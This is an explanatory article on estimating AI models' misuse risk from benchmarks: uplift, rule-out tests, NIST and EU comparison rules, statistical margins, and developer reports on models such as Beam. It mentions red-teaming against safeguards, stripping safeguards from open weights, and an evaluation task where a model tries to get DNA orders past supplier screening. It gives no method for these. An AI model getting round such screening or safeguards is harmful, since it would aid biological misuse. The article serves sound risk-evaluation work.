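# Comparing an AI Model's Misuse Risk with Public Benchmarks, and the Limits of Such Comparisons

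## Misuse risk, uplift and benchmarks: the basic ideas

Developers of large AI models test each new model before releasing it. Some tests measure general ability, such as university science or mathematics. Others measure knowledge and skills that a person would need to do serious harm, such as practical virology or breaking into computer networks. A new model usually scores higher than the last one on the general tests, and its developer then has to say what the increase means for misuse. A model that scores higher on chemistry exams is probably better at chemistry, which could make misuse considerably more likely or more harmful. But the increase could also matter little, because making a weapon takes equipment, materials, practice and somebody who wants one, and exam scores don't measure any of these.

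The easiest first step is to compare the two groups of results with each other and with the results of models the public already uses. How much a developer can learn from this depends on what it is trying to estimate, and on how much else has to happen before the capability a test measures leads to harm.

### What the developer is trying to estimate

Misuse risk combines the probability that people deliberately use a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. This definition, which excludes accidents, follows *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the American standards agency NIST. Under this definition, risk depends on the model, the motives and resources of malicious people, and society's defences against them.

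Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the same idea as a product, worked out separately for each way of causing harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Test results are mostly evidence about the middle factor. But a model could raise the total without changing that factor, by making misuse easy enough that more people try it.

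Decisions about whether to release a model usually focus on marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. This is a sensible measure, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk could climb over many releases even if each model adds very little.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to draw up threat profiles because nobody can estimate the risk of "misuse" in general. A threat profile describes who might misuse a model, for what task, by what steps and with what harm. The same ability can belong in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a national intelligence service would both want software that finds security flaws automatically, but for different purposes.

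Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured it against people who had the internet but no language model. Organisations use the term differently, however. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved. A developer who reports "limited uplift" could mean any of these.

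The companies' own safety policies mostly set a stricter standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) finds three requirements that recur in them. The people helped must be non-experts. The help must let them reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The model must give expert-level instruction that makes a material difference, meaning one that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. No benchmark measures whether a model meets this standard.

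The last definition is the human baseline, the score that people of stated expertise reach on the same test. It depends on how their scores are combined and on the test conditions, though readers tend to treat it as fixed. For a test on repairing faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two baselines from them: 54% for the experts' consensus and 42% for the median expert. A model that scored 48% would be above or below expert level depending on which baseline the developer reported. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they could not ask a colleague, as a working scientist probably would.

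### Two families of benchmark

Common public benchmarks are widely used, openly available tests of general ability. The best known is probably MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and many of the questions come from practice papers for real exams. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 (the answer is 76), while other questions require professional knowledge of law or medicine. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using exam statistics where they were available and educated guesses where they weren't.

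GPQA is narrower and much harder. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour online, while people with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Developers often quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

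Misuse-relevant benchmarks test knowledge or skills that a harmful task would require. Some have nearly the same format as general benchmarks. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses four-option multiple-choice questions, like MMLU, but covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous material, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of hazardous knowledge. A question might ask how a standard laboratory method works or what a common security tool is for.

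The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical laboratory work. Virologists wrote its questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, leaving out explicitly hazardous content. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, and 52% for the company's own model, Beam. These percentages are on a different scale from MMLU's. Someone ticking boxes at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand, so 52% on the VCT is a far stronger result than 52% on a four-option test.

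LAB-Bench tests skills that biology researchers use in their ordinary work, such as finding facts in the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. In one group of tasks, the test-taker reads a laboratory protocol with a planted error, such as a changed incubation temperature, and has to work out what spoiled the result. These tasks are harmless in themselves, but they are relevant to misuse because a harmful project would need the same skills.

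Hacking exercises differ most from an exam. The model works as an agent, which means that it runs commands against computers the testers have set up and reacts to the results. The larger exercises imitate a whole organisation. Anterola and colleagues use one that reproduces a 32-step attack on a company network and scores the agent by how far it gets. The agent always starts from the same point of entry, so its score is not evidence of whether it could have found a way in. They consider this exercise the best public stand-in for the ability that worries developers, but say it does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

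Li and colleagues' caution about WMDP applies to all benchmarks of this kind. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to put the knowledge together in the right order. Evaluators call this kind of test a rule-out test. It is easier than the harmful task, so failing it is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show whether the model has it. Beam scores more than twice as high as experts on the VCT, so that test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability in models of that strength.

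### From a score to a harm

Between a score and a harm there are several further matters of fact, and different kinds of study bear on each.

1. What the model does on a test. Benchmarks measure this and, strictly speaking, nothing else.

2. What the model can do when someone works to get the best out of it. That work is elicitation, and it includes better prompts, added tools, more computing time and further training. The evidence comes from repeating the tests with such help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to push performance as high as they can and, if a determined attacker could push harder, to allow for the difference.

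3. What the safeguards let through. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters on top. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get past these defences, gives the most direct evidence. So do the experiences of ordinary users: 89.6% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, users can remove the safeguards altogether.

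4. What a person achieves with the model. This is uplift, and it takes a trial, ideally one that assigns people at random to work with a model or without it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without. They also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, so a good part of the measured ability never reached the user.

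5. What the whole project needs. Serious harm usually comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. The rest may call for materials that governments control, or for skilled hands. Laboratory trials cover parts of the chain. For the remainder, analysts rely on expert judgement and on risk models, in which the chances of getting through each stage multiply.

6. Whether anyone attempts it. No test of a model bears on this. The evidence is in developers' monitoring of their own users, in incident reports and in police work.

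Elicitation can reveal more ability than the first score suggested. Most of the later factors make harm less likely: safeguards block some requests, users miss good answers, projects fail for lack of equipment, and few people want to kill strangers. Even so, a benchmark score is not a safe upper limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that single-question testing can err in either direction, since a patient user can spend hours with several models, checking one against another and going back over mistakes, which a benchmark run normally doesn't include.

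In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) concludes that high general capability does not have to mean high risk, and that a model some way behind the leaders on general tests may still be good at something dangerous.

### Saturation, contamination and external validity

Three more terms describe ways in which a benchmark can stop being informative.

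A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Parts of LAB-Bench have come close to this, so Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder successor, *LABBench2*. It makes models write out their answers and search for material themselves, whereas the original gave them answer options and supplied the figure. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. The models had not become worse at biology, so some of the near-perfect results on the old test must have come from its easier format.

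Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memorised answers among the causes of inflated scores. Any test openly available on the internet is at risk. Human participants can find the questions too. A few in the trial by Zhang and colleagues came across complete LAB-Bench questions while searching the web.

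External validity is how far a result holds outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that, in a trial, this concerns which people, tasks and settings the finding covers. For AI agents, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) frames it as whether an ability that shows up in a benchmark carries over to real use. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives a structural reason for doubt. If testers can specify a task precisely enough to score it automatically, developers can train for it, and real work is seldom specified so precisely. How much such faults undermine a particular score is an empirical question, and the answer varies a lot from test to test.

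### Why developers make the comparison anyway

Benchmarks are attractive mostly because they cost little to run. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to write, but that was a one-time expense, and anyone can now run it on any model. For its report on Beam, Reflection AI ran each of its automated biology tests three times on 13 models, each at its highest available reasoning effort. This gives a developer comparable results for a dozen rival models at once, which no trial with people has yet provided.

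Trials are slow by comparison. Zhang and colleagues' trial had 57 participants and allowed up to 13 hours for some tasks. The ten people without a scientific background worked through their questions over two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, and the team added it to the available models. By the time such a trial is published, developers are usually deciding whether to release newer models than the ones it tested.

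The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a typical example of a simple benchmark comparison. The programming model it evaluates scored 78.1% on the biology part of WMDP, while three already downloadable open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. These scores suggest that the new model adds little biological knowledge to what is freely available. The comparison does not establish whether the three older models are themselves harmless.

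Both the U.S. AI Safety Institute and Vanschoren would have developers run cheap tests on every model and keep expensive studies for models that give some cause for concern. The institute would escalate when results on tasks related to real harm are worrying or inconclusive. Vanschoren would escalate when a model passes a threshold of general capability, or when its developer intends it for a high-risk field. But Vanschoren also warns that a model can trail others on general tests and still be dangerous. A threshold on general capability would miss such models, and the exception for high-risk fields would not catch them, because it depends on the developer's intended use rather than on what someone else does with the model.

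## How a model is compared with a reference model

The comparison of Code World Model with three open models relies on two premises. The first is that the new model is no better at helping people cause harm than the reference models, and the second is that the risk from the reference models is acceptable. Benchmarks can support only the first premise. Evidence for the second has to come from elsewhere, such as a full risk assessment of the reference models or experience of what people have done with them.

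Two voluntary official documents describe how to make such comparisons. NIST AI 800-1, the American draft guidance that supplied the definition of misuse risk, treats them as one source of evidence among several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a developer whose model passes the comparison from some of its duties.

### The procedure in NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 in January 2025 and took comments on it until March 15. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

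Before training a new model, the developer picks one or more proxy models, which are deployed models that will probably have similar abilities, and uses evidence about them to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute prefers proxies that many people use and that researchers have studied closely. It wants developers to find out how often people misuse the proxy, how useful it is for real tasks with harmful potential, and how well its safeguards work. Much weaker and much stronger models are also worth examining. If a weaker model already presents some misuse risk, the developer should give priority to testing the new model for that risk.

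The developer then records which proxies it used and how much it expects the new model to differ from them. The forecast is less certain if the expected difference is large or the proxies were poorly tested. An uncertain forecast is a reason to test more often during training and to plan for stronger safeguards.

Once the developer has a model to test, it starts with tests that take few resources and moves to those that take more if the results warrant it. It should repeat the tests during training, after training, and after building the model into a product. It should also check how much the test questions overlap with the training data.

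In the last step, calibration, the developer compares its test results with what people have observed of the proxy models in real use, to learn what a given score means in practice. Suppose a proxy solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and a year of monitoring finds hardly any successful attacks made with its help. A new model that solves 62% is then not very alarming. The monitoring would be of little use in judging a model that solves 85%, because nobody has experience with a model that scores that high. Where nobody has collected such records, the institute suggests testing the proxies on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting.

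The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends that developers compare their past risk assessments with what the assessed models later did. Of its recommendations, this one is the most likely to reveal that a developer consistently underestimates or overestimates risk.

For chemical and biological misuse, the institute considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of what malicious people can do. For other models, it says, a comparison with proxies will typically be enough. This is somewhat circular, because a developer has to know that its model is behind the frontier before it can rely on the simpler method, and most of its evidence for this will come from the same tests. The arrangement works rather badly for a model that is close to its proxies, though it works well for one that is obviously weaker.

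NIST has since started separate guidance on automated benchmarks. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduces a first draft of that guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

### Absolute and relative conclusions

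An appendix to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's NIST AI 800-1 distinguishes two kinds of conclusion. An absolute conclusion is about what a model can do in the world. It requires a test that represents real misuse well, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software, or helping novices fix laboratory procedures similar to those a weapon would need. A relative conclusion is only about whether one model does better than another model, or than people. In the appendix's example, two models attempt capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The scores give some indication of which model would be more useful to an attacker, but they are evidence about risk only when combined with other evidence about how dangerous one of the models is.

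The conclusion a developer can draw depends on how the test relates to the harmful task. The institute lists five relations, shown below with its own examples. The last two columns follow from its descriptions.

| Relation to the harmful task | Example | What a low score supports | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | The model cannot do the task under these conditions | The model can do the task |
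| Safe proxy | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | The same, if the harmless version takes the same skills | The same, on the same condition |
| Subtask | Finding and fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware | The model probably cannot do the whole task alone | The model can do one step |
| Similar capabilities | Observing harmless use of a model in working biology laboratories | Some evidence of inability, weaker the less alike the tasks are | Some evidence of ability, and a way of ranking models |
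| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | The model lacks the dangerous ability | Very little |

Only a close match or a safe proxy can support an absolute conclusion that a model is dangerous. These two kinds of test are also the most expensive and the most likely to be hazardous or illegal, so developers do most of their testing with the other three kinds.

A model that fails one subtask of a long project probably couldn't complete the project unaided. But misuse usually involves a person, who may be able to do that subtask without help. For example, a model that is very bad at obtaining materials could still greatly help someone who already has them. Failure on a subtask is therefore good evidence that a model couldn't carry out the project autonomously, but weaker evidence that it would provide little uplift, unless the threat profile describes people who would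 be unable to do that subtask themselves.

Most common public benchmarks are in the last row. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a general science question set that is much easier than making new discoveries without supervision. MMLU and GPQA are tests of this sort. A model that does badly on them probably couldn't guide anyone through an advanced biology project, but a high score shows only that a model knows a lot of science. These benchmarks also have some use for comparing a model with a reference model, but the institute accepts distantly related tasks as evidence only where a large error is tolerable, such as when setting a cautious bound on what a model can do.

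### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the code's publication date as July 10, 2025 and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that developers must assess.

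An appendix to that chapter defines a "safe reference model". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a model to qualify:

1. The model reached the market before the chapter's publication, or else it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
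2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model, including its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it where the company has all the information that it would need for a full assessment, including the model's weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

The European rule is narrower than the American procedure because it requires a company to know the reference model well. A company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a safe reference, whereas a NIST proxy can be any deployed model. But the European rule is generous about older models, since one released before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without having been through the full process, provided the other two conditions hold.

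A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. The developer may disregard small increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

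Although the benchmarks are "light-weight", Samwald and colleagues require the developer to run them under the same rules as its main evaluations, which means eliciting the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could. The benchmarks must also be at least state of the art. This should exclude saturated ones, since two models that both score 97% on an old test may still differ in capability.

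The status relaxes four duties:

- The developer need not bring in independent evaluators before release.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It need not update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided that the model has the status for every risk identified.
- It need not publish a summary of that report. If all its models have the status, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

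The developer still has to assess the risks itself, put safeguards in place and report to the AI Office before release. In the report, the developer must justify its choice of reference model and explain how the new model meets the criteria and why no outside evaluator took part. If something undermines the case for the model's safety, the developer has to update the report whatever the model's status.

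The argument for this rule is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and it would be wasteful to spend weeks of their time on a small model that is plainly weaker than one they have already examined. The choice of which duties to relax is more troubling. All four give outsiders some view of the model, so a mistaken comparison also removes some of the people best placed to discover the mistake. The AI Office still sees the justification, and much depends on how closely the Office reads it.

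The Code also makes a simpler comparison. It does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This argument rests purely on marginal risk, since a thief would gain nothing that isn't already freely available.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, devotes a section of its template safety framework, which companies can adapt, to the rule for similar models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported in July 2025 that the underlying rules would become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

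### How precisely a test can compare two models

The Code does not define a "negligible" margin of error in numbers. An invented example illustrates how much the comparison depends on how that term is interpreted.

A candidate model scores 71.0% on a misuse-relevant benchmark of 300 questions, and its reference scores 70.2%. The candidate is ahead by 0.8 points, which amounts to two or three questions. Other questions of the same kind could easily have favoured the reference, so the developer needs to know how much the difference would vary from one set of questions to another. The usual measure is the standard error. If each model answered its own separate sample of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

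√(0.710 × 0.290 / 300 + 0.702 × 0.298 / 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, in this case from about −6.5 to +8.1 points. The candidate could be considerably weaker or stronger than the reference, so the test has not shown whether the models differ or are alike.

The developer can make the comparison more precise, without adding questions, by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions that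 exactly one of the two models gets right and *n* is the number of questions. Treating the samples as independent amounts to assuming that *d* is about 42%, as it would be if all the questions were equally hard for each model, but *d* is much lower for similar models.

The table gives the 95% interval for the same observed difference of 0.8 points, with more questions and with different rates of disagreement.

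| Questions | Separate samples | Same questions, models disagree on 20% | Same questions, models disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −6.5 to +8.1 | −4.3 to +5.9 | −2.8 to +4.4 |
| 1,000 | −3.2 to +4.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | −1.2 to +2.8 |
| 3,000 | −1.5 to +3.1 | −0.8 to +2.4 | −0.3 to +1.9 |

The developer needs a margin to conclude from such an interval that the candidate is "no more capable". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the standard procedure for engineering research, in which researchers declare, before seeing any data, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore, then check the whole interval against it. The upper end of the interval matters here because the concern is that the candidate may be better than the reference model, whereas in most fields the concern is that a new method may be worse than the old one. With a margin of two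 points, only the bottom right cell of the table passes.

This is very different from finding no statistically significant difference. All nine intervals in the table include zero, so none shows a significant difference, but the top left one is also compatible with an increase of eight points. A developer who took "within the margin of error" to mean "not significantly different" would have an incentive to run a smaller, noisier test, because it is easier to pass. If the candidate's true score were five points above the reference's, a test with 300 separate questions per model would miss the difference about seven times in ten, and one with 100 would miss it almost nine times in ten. The Code's wording is better because it requires the margin of error itself to be negligible. This reading requires a precise test, and the rule serves its purpose only if it is read this way.

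This precision requires more questions than many tests have. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many are needed to establish that two models are within two points of each other, based on how often compressed models and their originals disagree in published results. For MMLU, the typical requirement is 2,164 questions when both models answer the same ones and 7,727 when they answer separate samples. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the first figure to 8,656. GPQA requires 749 because the models disagree less often on it, but it has only 448 questions. These figures are low for misuse comparisons, because a compressed model is a close copy of its original, and models trained by different teams will usually disagree more. Singh also assumes that the true difference between the models is zero, and the requirement rises steeply as that difference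 approaches the margin.

Asking each question several times makes it possible to detect somewhat smaller differences in score. Miller calculates that, in an example with 198 questions (the same number as in GPQA Diamond), the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The improvement is limited because repetition reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of questions.

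The standard error can also be wrong. If several questions concern the same passage or experiment, a model that misunderstands it will miss them all, so the test provides less information than it would with the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard errors used for the table were 50% too small, every interval in it should be twice as wide.

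None of these calculations accounts for differences in how the evaluators ran the test. Singh scored the same model output on a set of school mathematics problems twice, changing only the software that extracts the final answer, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer that compares its own result with a figure from somebody else's report may be measuring this kind of difference. The developer should run both models itself, with identical settings and equal elicitation effort.

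Two models with equal scores can also differ in ways that matter for misuse. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found 145 pairs of models and tasks in which both versions had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, the two versions got different questions right. This is harmless for most purposes. But if a candidate model loses some marks on general microbiology and gains as many on the step where malicious novices usually fail, its total score is unchanged and the risk is higher. Developers should probably compare results by topic as well as in total, even though each topic has fewer questions and therefore a wider interval.

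### When a low score is reassuring

A rule-out test assumes that any model that could do the harmful task could also pass an easier test. If a model fails the easier test, it therefore cannot do the harmful task. This logic is valid, so the conclusion is sound as long as the test really is easier and the failure is genuine.

The first doubt is more serious than it looks, because people judge difficulty by human standards. An expert would find it easier to interpret a photograph of a failed experiment than to plan the whole project. A model with poor image recognition might fail to interpret the photograph but still be good at planning, and its user could describe what it showed. For that model, the test would be harder than the help it's supposed to rule out. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly says that any substitute task in a red-teaming exercise should be at least as easy as causing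 the real harm, taking into account the difficulty that safeguards add.

A model may fail a test despite having the ability it measures if the evaluators elicited that ability poorly. The model can score low because of a clumsy prompt, missing tools, a software fault, or a tendency to refuse questions that sound dangerous. Samwald and colleagues want evaluation teams to have the engineering support to check the results for faults and refusals. Eliciting two models equally poorly does not solve the problem, because the newer one may have more untapped ability.

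Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass the cheap test 95% of the time, and a model without it 40% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises to about 21%, which justifies a more expensive test, although the model probably still lacks the ability.

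If poor elicitation means a dangerous model would pass only 60% of the time, failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 7%, which hardly justifies running the test. Improving general ability also makes the test uninformative. Once harmless models pass 95% of the time, as dangerous ones do, the probability stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails.

This is why a high score by itself shows only that the developer needs better tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that cheap benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic testing then fails to confirm. It would be a mistake for a developer to announce a danger based on a multiple-choice test, or to dismiss the result because such tests often give false alarms. Only more rigorous testing can show whether a particular result is a false alarm.

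### What the reference model passes on

Even a perfect comparison carries over any mistakes made in assessing the reference model. If evaluators missed a dangerous ability in the reference, a candidate with the same ability will match it on every benchmark and be wrongly cleared too. As a developer clears more models against the same reference, more of them depend on that one assessment.

If a reference model later loses its status, Samwald and colleagues would give the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. During that time, the candidate model can stay on the market with its relaxed duties, unless the developer has other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable. The provision also depends on somebody discovering the error.

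The reference model may have been acceptable for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, it may have been available only through the company's own service, where filters blocked dangerous requests and staff could close accounts. A candidate with identical scores but freely downloadable weights would pose a very different risk, because people could run it without those controls. The European rule therefore requires the developer to consider differences in safeguards and other characteristics as well as scores. A lower price can also raise the expected harm, because a model that matches its reference at a twentieth of the cost may attract many more attempts at misuse.

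Small errors can also build up over a series of comparisons. Under the Code, a model cleared by comparison still goes through the developer's own risk assessment, and the AI Office still has a report on it, so it appears able to serve as a safe reference for later models. If each model in the series scores one point more than the last, and the developer treats one point as negligible, the tenth will be ten points above the original, even though every comparison found only a negligible difference. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full independent evaluation, however old that model is.

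## What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their comparisons in model reports, also called model cards or system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. The developer chooses the tests, the reference models and the wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025 and recommends more transparency where developers still report little.

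Two reports from late 2026 illustrate how much a risk rating depends on what the developer compares its model with. Reflection AI's Beam scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which writes biosecurity tests and runs them for developers. Both models scored far higher than experts do. Yet Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" and released the weights, while OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", a level at which it requires strong safeguards before release. The nine-point gap can't explain such different ratings, but the developers also used different baselines. Reflection AI asked whether Beam adds to what people can already do with other downloadable models, whereas OpenAI compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2021.

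### Beam's scores

The report gives Beam's general scores and its misuse-relevant scores in separate parts. The table combines some of them and includes Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for comparison.

| Test | What it covers | Beam | Kimi K3 | Expert reference | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.6% | 93.5% | – | 6th of 8 |
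| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 36.0% | 46.9% | – | 6th of 8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th of 13 |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th of 13 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Practical virology | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% | joint 3rd of 13 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31% | 1st of 13 |

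Kimi K3 leads on both general tests, and by about ten points on the two broader biology tests. On the two tests closest to misuse, the models score about the same. Ranking these models by their general science scores would therefore underestimate how Beam compares with its rivals on dangerous pathogens. Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, because the test has 100 questions and only one percentage point separates the top five models.

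The ranking changes again on other tests. On the chemistry part of WMDP, where the models range from 58.6% to 78.2%, Beam scored 62.4% and Kimi K3 scored 77%. Beam came eleventh of 13 on both tasks in which a model works as an agent to design DNA orders. In one of these tasks, the model tries to get an order past DNA suppliers' safety screening. Beam averaged 27.9% on it, but scored 51.6% and ranked fifth when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each item. The higher figure is relevant only to an attacker who is willing to try repeatedly and can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Both figures are rough because each task has only ten items.

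All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, where the lowest model score was 48.3%. But the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered all of them. The references also use different averages. The one for World-Class Biology is a score above the experts' mean, and those for molecular biology and pathogens are scores above their median.

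For hacking, Reflection AI used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks. The two best models solved 31. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges. Beam solved only nine of these, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that simply lacked skill would be unlikely to show this pattern, so Beam may have had trouble with the software through which it issued commands. Reflection AI had not tuned that software for hacking and admits that better software could raise the score materially, but it thinks Beam is too far from being a fully autonomous attacker for this to change the conclusion.

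Of the tests mentioned so far, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and WMDP are public. SecureBio shares its tests with developers in dated releases, and Irregular keeps its challenges private. Beam was compared with other open-weight models and, for biology, with experts. These comparisons and test results informed its ratings under the company's Open Safety Framework. Beam was rated "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, which means that it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

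### The trial of Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI also ran a small human trial, which is unusual for an open-weight release. The participants had no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, using only the assigned model. The company excluded one further participant who did not finish.

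An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, drew up the marking scheme with two external specialists. The scheme had 14 weighted items, each marked pass or fail. These items made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages without failing. One expert marked all the plans.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten participants with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1.

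Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and that the results for one pathogen may not hold for others. It sees slight evidence that Beam is the safer model and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

This conclusion has some support for Beam. A person's uplift cannot exceed their score with the model, and the only Beam user who scored above zero scored about 4. Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out, so failing to write a good one is informative. But ten people is a small sample. Even if one novice in ten could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. The participants also had only five hours and no internet access beyond the model, so the trial is weak evidence of what a determined person could do over several months.

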